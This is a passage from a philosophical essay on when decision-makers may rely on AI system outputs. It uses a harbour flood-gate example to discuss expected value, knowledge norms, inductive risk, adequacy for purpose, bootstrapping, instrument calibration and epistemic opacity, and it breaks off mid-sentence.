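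The size of the stakes doesn't change the threshold, but it makes a large difference to whether a check is worth its cost. An analysis doesn't get cheaper as the possible loss gets smaller, so nobody would spend £100,000 on checking the garden sluice. The high stakes at the harbour are a reason to buy better checks, even where the odds are the same as for the sluice.

### Known probabilities as reasons

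Hawthorne and Stanley can accept most of this. They think some version of expected utility theory determines what a person should do, and their own rule covers the reasons for doing it. On their view, the engineer who installs the gate after it passes the better check should do so because the gate is very probably sound.

These probabilities are *epistemic*, meaning they depend on everything the person knows. Suppose a driver at a fork in the road has asked five people where a restaurant is, and three pointed left. For her, the probability that it is on the left may be 0.6. If she knows that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, she can treat that as a reason to go left, but she can't treat "the restaurant is on the left" as one. She could also use the fact that three out of five people pointed left.

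That last option helps answer Stephen Schiffer's objection that children and animals seem to act sensibly on partial beliefs without having any concept of probability. It also makes the rule easier for the engineer to follow, since she may find it much simpler to know that independent tests confirmed 97 of the last 100 comparable designs than to know that the probability is 0.97.

Their account also has the less comfortable implication that the engineer should sometimes refuse a check. Hawthorne and Stanley hold that whatever a person knows has a probability of 1 for that person. If the engineer knows that the gate will hold, installing it unchecked is worth £2 million, while paying for the better check first reduces that to £1.8 million. She should then refuse the check, however bad a failure would be. They apply similar reasoning to someone who leaves the house knowing that he has turned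 off the coffee pot but still feels anxious about it, and suggest that he arguably shouldn't go back. This is harder to accept for a flood barrier. As with the surgeon, they can say that she doesn't know the gate will hold when the stakes are high, but their verdict on checking then depends on pragmatic encroachment.

### Must one know the probability?

Cresto (2010), in *On Reasons and Epistemic Rationality*, sets aside the general rule and objects to the demand that people use a probability claim as a reason only if they know it to be true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection, if the probabilities are a person's own degrees of confidence, she can violate this demand while seeming to do nothing wrong. One response is that she knows how confident she is and can use that as her reason, but people don't always know this. Someone who takes an umbrella may be 70%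 confident of rain without being able to put a figure on it, and may never form the thought that rain is likely.

The difficulty is greatest near the threshold. Suppose the engineer's best estimate is 0.981. Installing the gate has the higher expected value if she can't have it checked, but she could easily have arrived at 0.979 from the same evidence, so she hardly knows that the probability is above 0.98. A defender of the knowledge norm can reply that she does know something less exact, for example that the probability is between 0.96 and 0.99, and that she should decide on that basis.

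One rule for deciding with a range of probabilities, from the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the option with the best worst case. Over this range, installing the gate unchecked is worth anything from −£2.0 million to £1.0 million, so Wald's rule favours a new design over an unchecked gate. A less cautious rule might favour the gate. If the better check is available, either rule leads to using it, because it is worth between £1.33 million and £1.68 million and beats both alternatives at every point in the range. The engineer can therefore choose the check without knowing the exact probability.

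Schwarz also objects to the reply that Mary's real reason for turning left is that Ted is there, which she knows. If the man is instead a stranger who looks exactly like Ted, turning left is still the right decision, but her reason is false. She could say her reason is that it *looks* as if Ted is there, but Schwarz thinks the rule is no longer very interesting if people can satisfy it just by knowing how things look to them. The engineer has the same problem if the report of 97 successes in 100 is wrong, because she then knows only what the report says.

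Stanley replied in the comments below the post that Mary knows the probability that Fred is there is high enough to justify turning, and that the knowledge norm concerns her reasons for turning, not whether she should turn. He also argued that decision theory doesn't explain why people use the word "know" when they criticise each other's actions. This is a fair defence of the norm as an account of reasons. It also means that an authority deciding only whether to install the gate can use decision theory.

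Schwarz's second example counts against the idea that knowledge is enough. Someone offers Fred and Ted a bet that costs one cent and pays infinite happiness if the Anarchist Pogo Party of Germany wins the next federal election. Both men reasonably put the chance of this at about 0.0001. Ted turns the bet down. In some contexts it is true to say that he knows the party won't win, yet refusing seems irrational. Stanley agreed that Ted ought to take the bet, but pointed out that his own book had defended only the claim that knowledge is necessary. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who says she knows the gate will hold and turns down a check that is almost free.

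### What goes into the decision table

Brian Weatherson gives knowledge a different role. Decision theorists often set out a problem as a table, with a row for each option, a column for each way the world might be, and the resulting outcome in each cell. In *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, Weatherson (2012) argues that knowledge is needed to draw up this table. Fassio and Gao, in *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, put his rule this way: a possible state of the world belongs on the table if and only if the decision-maker doesn't know that it isn't the actual state. So the engineer can leave out the column in which the gate breaks if she knows that the gate will hold. Otherwise, she includes that column and weights it by its probability. Weatherson has since argued, in *Knowledge*, that people can take what they know as given in every inquiry about what to do.

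Every decision table leaves out some possibilities, such as steel turning to glass overnight, and the rule gives a reason for leaving them out. Blackson (2016), in *Against Weatherson on How to Frame a Decision Problem*, agrees that some sensible decisions would stop being sensible if people had to include states they know not to obtain, but denies that this is true of all sensible decisions and offers a counterexample to the rule. The surgeon's case also seems to count against the rule. If she knows that the left kidney is the diseased one, the rule removes the column in which she takes out the wrong one, and with it her reason to check the notes.

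Weatherson could answer that the surgeon's options affect what she knows. On his version of pragmatic encroachment, knowledge depends on the odds a person faces and not directly on the size of the stakes. A person believes something only if they are confident enough in it that any bet on it they actually face is a good one. This matches the threshold, which also depends on the ratio of loss to gain. His view can also handle Liz's £3 bet on her place of birth, where the stakes are small but the odds are terrible. But he then has to say that she stops knowing where she was born when someone offers her the bet.

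Sarah Moss argues that degrees of confidence can be knowledge, just as full beliefs can. According to a review of her book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a person believes that the gate will probably hold if they are confident enough that it will, and they don't need a special kind of sentence about probabilities in their head. The engineer's 97% confidence could then be knowledge, provided that she formed it in the right way, and she wouldn't need to know a separate fact about the probability. Moss still has to explain in what sense 97% confidence can be true, since the gate will either hold or not.

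With these amendments the two approaches are close, and Jonathan Weisberg argues in *Knowledge in Action* that they were never as incompatible as critics claimed. In practice, an engineer using expected value still asks how large the possible loss is and whether a check would change her decision, while one following the knowledge norm asks whether she is entitled to rely on the numbers at all.

### Who sets the cost of an error

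So far the authority has chosen *B* and *L* for itself, but an AI output can reflect choices that other people have already made. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid judging how bad an error would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on the consequences of a mistake. Philosophers now call the risk of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

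Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses, but should supply probabilities and leave the decisions to the people who have to act. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, recounts Jeffrey's example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a monkey. An error would be more serious in one case than in the other, so a single verdict that the vaccine is safe can't serve both. If they are given a probability instead, each can compare it with their own threshold.

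On Jeffrey's view, the gate's design document should state a probability. If it states only that the gate will withstand the load, the authority can't tell whether the confidence in that claim was 0.9 or 0.999, and only 0.999 would meet its threshold.

Several philosophers doubt that probabilities are as free of value judgments as Jeffrey supposed. Daniel Steel points out that anyone who calculates a probability has already accepted some data, background knowledge and a model, any of which could be wrong. Eric Winsberg argues that climate modellers often choose between methods that balance risks differently, and that these choices reflect values. Wendy Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates how much social values influence estimates of uncertainty in climate prediction.

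Karaca finds a clearer case in machine-learning systems that sort things into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer. Developers train these classifiers on examples with known answers, searching for the rule that minimizes the total penalty for errors. Karaca argues that the data can't settle how large the penalty should be for each kind of error, so developers have to make a social value judgment while building the model, before any user decides whether to accept it.

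Suppose a classifier sorts X-ray images of the gate's welds into sound and faulty. If its developers penalise both kinds of error equally, then under the threshold formula it should label a weld sound whenever the weld is more likely than not to be sound. If they penalise passing a faulty weld 49 times as heavily as rejecting a sound one, it should do so only when the probability is above 0.98. The same images could produce either classifier, and the inspection report would use the same word, "sound", for both. The authority should therefore ask how the developers weighted the errors, or ask for the probability and apply its own threshold. This applies less directly to a general-purpose language model, whose developers are unlikely to have set any penalty for errors about steel gates.

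### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula works with any value of *p*, including a bad one. Schwarz accepts that decision theory doesn't determine where a person's confidence should come from. He thinks that when someone acts on irrational confidence, people should blame the confidence and not the action. The lack of guidance on confidence is a serious gap for anyone who relies on AI outputs. If the engineer copies a figure of 99% from the system's own answer, the formula ranks installing the gate unchecked above commissioning a new design. A figure based on the system's record with similar designs would be better, but if the gate is unusual, that record may include few similar designs.

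Using a check makes the exact value of *p* less important, since the better analysis is worth buying for any *p* between 0.85 and 0.998. But the authority then has to know how many faults the check catches, and the result is sensitive to that figure. The check's past record may be misleading, because a check that relies on the same assumptions as the design tends to miss the same faults.

Losses may also fall on people who aren't party to the decision. Suppose that a failure would cost the authority £98 million and the households behind the harbour another £900 million. The threshold rises to 0.998. A pass from the better check leaves the probability at about 0.997, which is too low, and the policy of checking and then installing now loses £1.25 million on average. A second check of the same quality and price would raise the probability after two passes to about 0.9997 and make the policy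 worthwhile again, but only if the two checks miss different faults. Even with every loss included, this calculation weighs the authority's savings against the households' losses as if both belonged to one person, although people may reasonably take risks with their own homes that they have no right to take with their neighbours'.

Expected values are averages, so they matter most to those who make many similar decisions. About 1 in 300 of the gates that pass the better check would be unsound. A manufacturer that installed thousands of them could pay for the failures with its savings on the rest. The town has only one harbour, and later gains wouldn't benefit anyone who had drowned. Irreversible harm also takes away the chance to learn from a mistake and do better. The authority can't undo a flood, but if it waits for a new design, it can still install the old one next year. The comparison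 should give some value to keeping that choice open, which the £98 million leaves out.

The sums also allow for only two outcomes, a sound gate and an unsound one. A strong gate could jam open, or hold while water came around the end of the barrier. Under Weatherson's rule, the engineer may leave such outcomes off her table only if she knows they won't happen. More often, people leave them off because they haven't thought of them. An analysis of the gate's strength wouldn't find them either, however many structural faults it caught.

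Deciding which knowledge is relevant is part of the problem, and it may be harder than dealing with uncertainty. The harbour master might know that silt builds up against the sill every autumn, and the maintenance crew might know that the power supply fails in storms. Either fact could matter more than whether *p* is 0.97 or 0.98. The Reason-Knowledge Principle doesn't specify which of the many things people know they should consider. Hawthorne and Stanley's test of whether a choice depends on a claim is useful only once someone has thought of the claim. Formulas for weighing uncertain outcomes and rules for deciding with a range of probabilities wouldn't lead the engineer to ask the maintenance crew about the power supply either.

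## Adequacy for purpose, and whether it must be confirmed first

Silt against the sill and power failures in storms could make the gate calculation a poor basis for deciding what to install in this harbour, even if the calculation is correct. A false premise can also serve its purpose, as Newton's law did for Gao's Mary. To call a premise adequate is to claim that it serves its purpose. It helps to know exactly what this claim means before asking whether anyone has to confirm it.

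### Adequate once, and adequate as a rule

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, developed her account of adequacy for scientific models but means it to cover other tools too. It responds to a worry about computer simulations that Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz raised in 1994. They warned that nobody can establish with certainty that a model's assumptions are true, and that an impressive record doesn't guarantee future success. They still thought a good fit with observations could partly confirm a model. Parker finds even talk of partial confirmation misleading, because modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. People who think a good fit has confirmed the whole model may trust its other results without good grounds. She wants evaluators to test the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

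A purpose is a goal, such as predicting whether the water will rise above a certain level. Goals are often vague. "Forecast the surge" could mean getting the height right to within ten centimetres or just getting the answer right on whether to close a gate, and evaluators have to settle which before they can judge anything. Parker then gives two definitions:

- *Adequacy in an instance.* A tool is adequate for a purpose in a particular instance of use if and only if using it in that instance achieves the purpose.
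- *Adequacy in a context of use.* A tool is adequate for a purpose in a context of use if and only if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose.

Her example of the second definition is a storm-surge model. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the surge at certain places on the coast will exceed hazardous levels in the next 48 hours. If the model is adequate, they are very likely to be right whenever they use it by their usual method and in their usual circumstances (with the power on and a climate like today's). A model that nobody has ever used could meet this definition, since the definition concerns what would happen if forecasters used it.

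A tool can meet either definition without meeting the other. A surge model that is right in 99 storms out of 100 is adequate in its context, but not in the storm it gets wrong. Parker also describes a climate scientist whose model is adequate in one instance, because she uses it to work out correctly what caused most of the warming since 1950, though she would often go wrong if she used it in a similar way on other questions.

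Parker says that the probability required to count as "very likely" depends on how much it matters to achieve the purpose. In the gate example with a £98 million loss, the threshold was 0.98. She also points out that the user, never the tool, achieves the purpose or fails to.

### Five things that have to fit together

According to Parker, a model is adequate only if it jointly suits five things: the target it represents, the user, the method of use, the circumstances and the goal. Philosophers of science have mostly studied the relation between model and target, but a mismatch with any of the other four can be just as damaging. Suppose the authority has built its barrier and must decide before each storm whether to close the gate. The table shows how a system with a good general record could fail the authority.

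| What has to fit | At the harbour | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Water level at the harbour mouth | The system is good on open coasts and poor in narrow inlets |
| User | The duty officer | She mistakes height above mean sea level for depth at the gate |
| Method | Running the system on readings from three weather stations | Small errors in the readings grow into large ones in the forecast |
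| Circumstances | A winter storm at night | The data link fails in high winds |
| Goal | Predicting whether the water will pass four metres | The average error is small, but the highest surges come out too low |

An accurate forecast can still be inadequate if it arrives too late to act on. Suppose a flood gate takes six hours to close and the weather data arrive twelve hours before the water peaks. A detailed simulation predicts the peak to within five centimetres but takes ten hours to run. Its forecast arrives two hours before the peak, four hours after the gate needed to start closing.

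A much cruder system treats the harbour as a rectangular basin, leaves out waves and runs in a minute. Its forecasts are always between 30 and 50 centimetres too high. The duty officer knows this and subtracts 40, leaving an error of at most ten centimetres either way. If she closes the gate whenever the corrected figure is above 3.9 metres, she will never miss a peak above four metres, and she will close it needlessly only for some peaks between 3.8 and 4. The crude system is therefore adequate for deciding when to close the gate, unlike the accurate one. The reverse could be true for setting the gate's design load, because ten hours of computing would be no obstacle and leaving out the waves would be a serious fault.

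Real forecasters similarly correct the output of weather models for known biases. Parker concludes that evaluators often can't judge the parts of a model one at a time, since an error in one part may offset an error elsewhere. At the harbour, an improvement could therefore be dangerous. If the provider replaced the crude system with an unbiased one and nobody told the duty officer, she would go on subtracting 40 centimetres and leave the gate open for peaks of up to 4.3 metres.

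### How to find out whether a system is adequate

Evaluators can start with the model's design. In Parker's example, a climate model that represents the ocean as a slab with no internal currents can't be adequate for learning how ocean currents will change, and evaluators can tell this without running it. This approach is less useful with a large language model, since evaluators can infer little from its general design about how it handles steel gates. An engineer could still learn something by checking whether it had access to the harbour's tide records or to a program for calculating stresses.

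Engineers can also test components, sometimes specifying in advance that one part of a model must come within, say, 5% of the observed values. Direct testing examines the whole system in a sample of the uses that matter. The strength of that evidence depends on the sample's size and whether it is random or contains mostly easy cases.

Direct testing is often impossible or undesirable. Directly testing a model that predicts where radioactive material would go after a nuclear reactor breach would require a breach. Evaluators instead check how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, success there may be only weak evidence that the model would work at the reactor. The authority would have the same difficulty with its forecast of a 1-in-200-year surge, because it can test the system only on smaller storms.

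There is no agreed method for combining all this evidence into a verdict. Parker discusses a model that Haasnoot and colleagues built to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They compared its results with past observations and with more complex models, and asked experts and stakeholders whether it responded plausibly to changes such as different dikes. After answering yes to a series of questions, they concluded that the model was adequate, but Parker notes that they didn't explain why those answers together were enough.

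Joel Katzav has argued that the adequacy-for-purpose approach is too demanding, because there are so many factors to consider that it will often remain unclear whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term changes to within stated margins. He would have evaluators ask instead whether a model's results are *real possibilities*, roughly, things that nobody has good reason to rule out. Parker replies that this is also a question about adequacy, but for an easier purpose, and that choosing an easier purpose is often sensible. If evaluators remain uncertain about every purpose of interest, she thinks the problem is the state of the evidence, not her account.

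The reply is fair, but an easier purpose may not support the decision at hand. Evidence that a seven-metre surge is a real possibility would justify an evacuation plan, but the authority would need to know how likely such a surge is to decide whether a stronger gate is worthwhile.

### Whose purpose it is

Purposes also reflect what people care about. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, connect Parker's account to the dispute over the *value-free ideal*, which holds that only indicators of truth should count when scientists assess a hypothesis. They argue that the dispute depends on an unstated premise that if assessment aims only at truth, then only indicators of truth are relevant to it. On that premise, anyone who thinks cost, speed or safety is also relevant must deny that assessment aims only at truth and explain what else it aims at. Lusk and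 Elliott propose that it aims at adequacy for purpose.

Lusk and Elliott's main example comes from Rudner, who asked how sure an inspector must be, from a sample, that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The answer depends on whether the buckles are for trouser belts or seat belts. Jeffrey objected, using his vaccine example, that the inspector would then both accept and reject a single hypothesis. Lusk and Elliott answer that there are two further hypotheses, one that the claim about the buckles is adequate for making trouser belts and the other that it is adequate for making seat belts. An inspector can accept one and reject the other without confusion.

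Values also affected the design of the Rhine delta model. The modelling team needed to run it many times, so they chose a structure that was quick to calculate, and they accepted some inaccuracy as long as it was too small to matter to the decision.

People's values help determine what counts as doing the job, but evidence has to show whether the system does it, so nobody can call a system adequate just because they want it to be. Whoever defines the job still has a lot of influence. A port operator who loses money each time the gate closes and a family living behind the harbour wall would tolerate very different numbers of needless closures. If a provider says only that its system is "adequate for surge forecasting", it has either decided for them how many needless closures are acceptable or left the question undecided.

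### Does anyone have to confirm it first?

Suppose the AI system that designed the gate is in fact adequate in the context in which the authority uses it. There are four main positions on what else, if anything, has to be true before the authority may rely on the design:

1. Nothing else. The output need only be adequate in fact.
2. The authority may rely on the output by default, unless it has a reason for doubt.
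3. Someone must have independent, positive evidence that the output or the system is adequate.
4. The decision-maker must personally confirm that it is.

### When adequacy in fact is enough

The first view is easy to refute if "adequate" means adequate in a particular case. Suppose the system's calculation used a water depth of five metres instead of six, and a steel strength only 60% of the real value. The first mistake reduces the calculated load from about 161,000 newtons per metre to about 106,000. But a gate that could just carry that load in the weaker steel can carry about 176,000 in the real steel, so it holds. The gate served its purpose, but an authority that relied on this design without any check was lucky.

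Defenders can ask for adequacy in a context of use instead, which brings them close to *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Computational reliabilism applies a similar idea to computer systems. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* gives a basic version of reliabilism, which requires that the process be highly reliable and that the believer have no *defeaters* (reasons to doubt the belief). The design with two mistakes fails the reliability condition, because a system that makes such mistakes will usually produce bad gates. Parker doubts that a tool could succeed across a whole type of use by luck.

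Luck can still enter when someone chooses the tool. Suppose ten officials each draw one of ten systems from a hat. Only one system is adequate, and none of the officials has heard anything against the one they drew. On this view, one official relies on his system properly and the other nine do not, although all ten took the same care. That may be acceptable as an account of whose beliefs are justified, but it doesn't help an official decide what to do, since he can't tell before acting whether he drew the adequate system.

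The view is right that confirming that a system is adequate doesn't make it so. A system can fail even when the authority has favourable test reports for it, and then the gate will fail too.

### Relying by default

People accept most of what others tell them without checking, and could hardly live otherwise. In 1993 Tyler Burge proposed that a person is entitled to accept what someone presents to them as true, if they can understand it, unless there are stronger reasons not to. By *entitlement* he means a right to hold a belief even without having a reason for it. He thinks people have similar entitlements to rely on perception and memory. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) identifies two entitlements that support his view of testimony: the hearer may by default rely on her own understanding of what she hears and on the rationality of its source.

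The second of these probably doesn't extend to a language model. A person's clear, detailed explanation of why a steel gate will hold is some evidence that they know about steel, because most people who don't couldn't give one. A language model has learned from vast amounts of such text and can write just as fluently when its explanation is wrong. Suppose the design document states that the steel is tough enough for freezing weather and cites a real standard, but the standard covers thinner plates than the ones in the gate. The engineer understands the sentence and nothing in it looks odd, so the default permits her to accept it. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested made errors of the same kind.

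Elizabeth Fricker thinks such a default is too generous even between people. In *Against Gullibility*, she disputes the thesis that, barring special circumstances, a hearer may assume without evidence that a speaker is trustworthy. She thinks hearers have to assess the speaker as they go along. An engineer can do this to some extent with a colleague, by noticing hesitation or a vague answer to a follow-up question. Such signs are less useful with AI systems, since emphatic wording is at best a weak guide to whether their answers are right.

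A defender of Burge can point to the words "unless there are stronger reasons not to". The warning in the interface and the published error rates are such reasons, so the engineer has lost her default entitlement and must find evidence to replace it. This is a good reply, and it means that the default view and the demand for positive evidence lead to much the same advice for anyone who knows how these systems fail. They differ mainly over users who have never heard of the failures, and a person about to approve a flood barrier has no excuse for not knowing about them.

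### Evidence from outside the system

The demand for positive evidence raises an old problem of regress. If the authority may rely on the surge system only after checking its output against tide-gauge records, it seems that it may rely on the tide gauge only after checking that against something else, and so on without end. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes a general principle of this kind, which Cohen proposed in 2002, that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. The principle is hard to satisfy for the most basic sources. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen 2010) explains that it seems people can't trust their senses without first having grounds to think them reliable, and can't get those grounds without first using their senses.

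If the requirement is dropped, so that a source can give people knowledge before they know anything about its reliability, they can apparently use the source's own outputs to show that it is reliable. Wright (2011), in *Frictional Coherentism*, a comment on Ernest Sosa's work, presents a dilemma between this problem and the one that comes from keeping the requirement.

Jonathan Vogel's example of this is a driver called Roxanne, who doesn't know whether her fuel gauge works and has no other way of telling how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She believes that the tank is full because of the reading, and then concludes that the gauge was right because the reading matches the tank. She does the same the next day, when it reads "¼". After ten days she has counted every reading as correct, and she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*,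 and nearly all of them agree that something is wrong with the reasoning.

Cohen gives a similar case, in which he tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards and writing down that each one is the colour it looks. If red things always looked green to him, he would still get full marks. He could have predicted before he started that every card would count in his favour, and a test that someone is certain to pass can't confirm anything. Bayes' rule shows why. It gives the odds that the gauge is reliable after a test as

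$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{reliable})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unreliable})}$$

In Roxanne's procedure, both probabilities are 1, so the odds that the gauge works never change, however many days she continues. Suppose she instead measures the fuel with a dipstick. A working gauge would always match the dipstick, while a broken one would match it by chance one time in four, so each match multiplies the odds by four. If she started with even odds, three matches bring them to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%.

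Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne's reasoning fails, and the answer also affects the default view. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) starts by supposing that she is justified on the first day in believing that the tank is full. She can see what the gauge reads, so she also seems justified in believing that it was right. If that holds for every day, she seems justified in believing that the gauge made no errors, and little more is needed to justify believing that it is reliable. Anyone who lets her trust the first reading has to reject one of these steps. Barnett finds each of them hard to reject, because Roxanne would have to believe something while withholding judgment on what plainly follows from it. He defends a qualified version of the view that her mistake comes at the start, when she trusts a source whose reliability is open to question.

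William Alston's account of justification is more tolerant. It doesn't require people to first be justified in thinking a source reliable, so, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, it allows them to use the track record of their senses as evidence that their senses are reliable. Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule against using an intermediate step to reach a conclusion that the original premises don't support. Roxanne breaks this rule, because a reading of "full" is not by itself evidence that the gauge works. Douven and Kelp object in *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) that a blanket ban on this type of reasoning goes too far and that more modest restrictions are enough.

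Users of AI systems can bootstrap without noticing. Barnett also describes a traveller on an island where some people always answer correctly, some always incorrectly and some at random. The traveller asks a stranger which kind he is and believes the answer. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did much the same when he asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. More subtly, an authority that has used a surge forecasting system for three years without comparing its forecasts with actual water levels may mistake familiarity with the system for a track record. Weisberg imagines a reader, Starla, who knows that a newspaper is reliable. She accepts one sentence and becomes very slightly more confident in the next because the paper has just been right. Weisberg and Cohen agree that she isn't entitled to even that small gain.

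Using a system does provide a little evidence about it. Cohen concedes that some faults in his colour vision might make the colours of things seem to keep changing, so the fact that they don't is some evidence against those faults. Likewise, an engineer who asks the system the same question five times and gets five different strengths for the gate has learned that something is wrong. If she gets the same figure each time, she has ruled out that fault, but a system that always makes the same mistake would also give the same figure each time.

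The regress threatens the authority less than it threatens a philosopher trying to justify trust in perception, because the authority doesn't have to certify every source before using any. It needs evidence about the source in question, and can get it from sources that aren't in question, such as a measured water level or a load test. Someone could question those too, and they would then need checking. At some point everyone relies on their eyes, and it seems reasonable to grant perception the kind of default trust Burge describes while refusing it to a new AI system.

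### Confirming it oneself

A minister can seem irresponsible if she relies on a design that she couldn't begin to assess. Locke saw little point in attending to what people say when they are only following someone else's direction. If decision-makers must personally confirm that a design is adequate, other people's test reports would not be enough.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to believe that other people have good reasons to believe it. Because a layperson is worse placed than an expert to judge the expert's subject, Hardwig holds that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. If the minister recalculated the stresses in the gate and got a different answer from her chief engineer, it would be sensible for her to conclude that she had made a mistake. Requiring her to confirm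 the design herself would substitute her less reliable calculation for the engineer's.

The chief engineer also depends on a laboratory for the properties of the steel, on surveyors for the depth of the channel and on programmers for the software she uses to check the stresses. If everyone had to confirm everything they rely on, no one could build a barrier, with or without AI.

Hardwig's argument works only if somebody actually has the good reasons, a condition that is easy to overlook when an AI system is involved. If the minister relies on the engineer, and the engineer has recalculated the stresses, then the minister is relying on a person who has evidence about the gate. But suppose the engineer assumes the provider tested the system on gates, while the provider assumes that any engineer will check the results. The minister may then believe that someone has good reasons when nobody does.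 The AI system can't just take the expert's place, because it is disputed whether a language model has reasons for its outputs at all. Even if it does, the authority would need grounds for thinking those reasons are good.

The minister still needs to know something herself when she relies on others. She can find out who did the checking, what they compared the output with and whether they were free to report a bad result. The engineer who presents the design has to know more than that, as Lackey's cancer specialist should have.

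### Calibrated instruments and general-purpose AI

People rely on measuring instruments every day without personally confirming, or simply assuming, that they work. Lusk and Elliott note that adequacy for purpose also applies to instruments. Suppose the engineer tests the gate with a load cell, a device that measures force. Before she uses it, a laboratory calibrates it by comparing its readings with known forces at, say, ten points between zero and 200,000 newtons. (The word has a different sense for forecasters, who are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) The laboratory issues a certificate stating the size of the errors, the forces and temperatures it covers, and when the next calibration is due. Other laboratories have checked the laboratory's reference forces against more accurate ones, in a chain that ends at a national standard.

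Calibration meets the demand for independent evidence. A laboratory checks the load cell against a reference rather than relying on the cell's own readings. The engineer doesn't have to repeat that work, and the chain of checks ends at a standard that everyone in the trade accepts.

Such a certificate is harder to write for a general-purpose AI system than for a load cell. A load cell that is accurate at 100,000 and 120,000 newtons will almost certainly be accurate at 110,000, because the metal inside it deforms smoothly. Questions to a language model have no such order, so a model that got two gate designs right may fail on a third that looks to an engineer like an easier version of both. The wording of the question is also part of the method, in Parker's sense, so two engineers who describe the same gate differently may be using the system in different ways.

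Load cells also tend to drift slowly, so if one passes calibration in spring and again in autumn, its readings over the summer were probably fine. That inference doesn't hold for a language model, which a provider can replace overnight. Some outputs also can't be checked against a known value in the way a laboratory checks a load cell against a known force, because nobody can supply, for example, a known 1-in-200-year surge. And unlike a load cell, a language model will answer questions about its own reliability as readily as any others, which makes bootstrapping tempting.

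These differences are matters of degree. An AI system that only predicts the water level at one harbour is fairly close to an instrument, because its operators can compare each forecast with the tide gauge. The authority can also make a general-purpose system more like an instrument by fixing the version, the wording of the questions and the kind of gate, and then testing it in exactly that use. A narrower context of use is more practical to test, but the test will support fewer decisions.

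### Who must confirm, how strongly, and for which use

The case for requiring independent evidence is strong where errors would be serious, but Hardwig's argument shows that the decision-maker needn't be the one who has it. Someone competent to judge the output should have evidence that didn't come from the system, and the decision-maker should be able to name that person. At the harbour, the chief engineer could fill this role for the gate and an oceanographer for the surge forecast. If nobody can say who confirmed the forecast, the authority should treat it as unconfirmed.

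How strong the evidence must be depends on the decision, and two probabilities are involved that people easily confuse. One is how often the system succeeds in this type of use. The other is how confident the evaluators are that it succeeds that often. Suppose that if the system is adequate, 99% of its gate designs are sound, and that if it isn't, 80% are. An evaluator who is 90% confident that it is adequate should put the probability that a given design is sound at

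$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.971$$

This is below the threshold of 0.98, although the system would easily exceed that threshold if it were adequate. The evaluator would need to be about 95% confident that the system is adequate before the authority could install a gate on that basis alone. If she can't reach that confidence, the authority can still have someone check the particular design.

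Any confirmation is also specific to a context of use, a term regulators use in a similar way for the role a model plays in a decision. The authority can define that context by writing down Parker's five items. For the gate-closing system, these would be the level at the harbour mouth, trained duty officers, a named version with 40 centimetres subtracted from its output, ordinary winter storms, and the goal of predicting whether the water will pass four metres. If any of them changes, someone has to judge whether the old evidence still applies. A new duty officer with the same training probably makes no difference, but a new version of the system does, as does using the same forecasts to decide how strong the next gate should be.

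## Whether one can know what an opaque system reports

An engineer may have good outside evidence that an AI system is adequate for designing steel gates and still be unable to follow how it arrived at a particular design. In 2009 Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know every element of it that is relevant to judging its result. By that definition, a conventional stress-analysis program is opaque to a minister but perhaps not to the people who wrote it, whereas a large language model is opaque to everyone, including its developers. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know that such a system's reports are true.

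### A doctor and a cancer forecast

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that in some high-stakes cases the user can't. In their example, an opaque AI system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return, and a doctor believes the prediction. He has evidence that the system works reliably. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system is opaque, so the doctor can't see how it reached the prediction.
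2. AI systems can malfunction, and this one might be malfunctioning now.
3. The doctor can't check whether the prediction is correct.
4. The stakes are high.
5. In these conditions, if his belief is true, that is a matter of luck.
6. Nobody knows something that they are merely lucky to be right about.
7. So the doctor doesn't know what the system has told him.

Few philosophers would dispute the sixth step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* traces it to Bertrand Russell and Edmund Gettier. In Russell's example, a man looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right.

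The fifth step is harder to establish. Philosophers often explain luck by a *safety condition*, which says that people know something only if they couldn't easily have been wrong about it. If the system is working and rarely breaks down, the doctor couldn't easily have been wrong, so he seems to meet this condition. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use their own version, Safety\*, and argue that the doctor's belief could easily be false *relative to his perspective*, despite his evidence that the system is reliable. For example, he might see the same screen whether the system was working or broken.

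Opacity matters here mainly because it prevents checking. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that it undermines clinicians' ability to test outputs against their own knowledge and experience. A doctor might notice that someone had typed centimetres instead of millimetres if the system listed the tumour's size among its reasons, but not if it showed only "12% risk".

This kind of luck has little to do with low probability. Say the system is right 97% of the time when it works and 50% of the time when it is broken, and that it is broken on one day in a hundred. The chance that a given prediction is right is then

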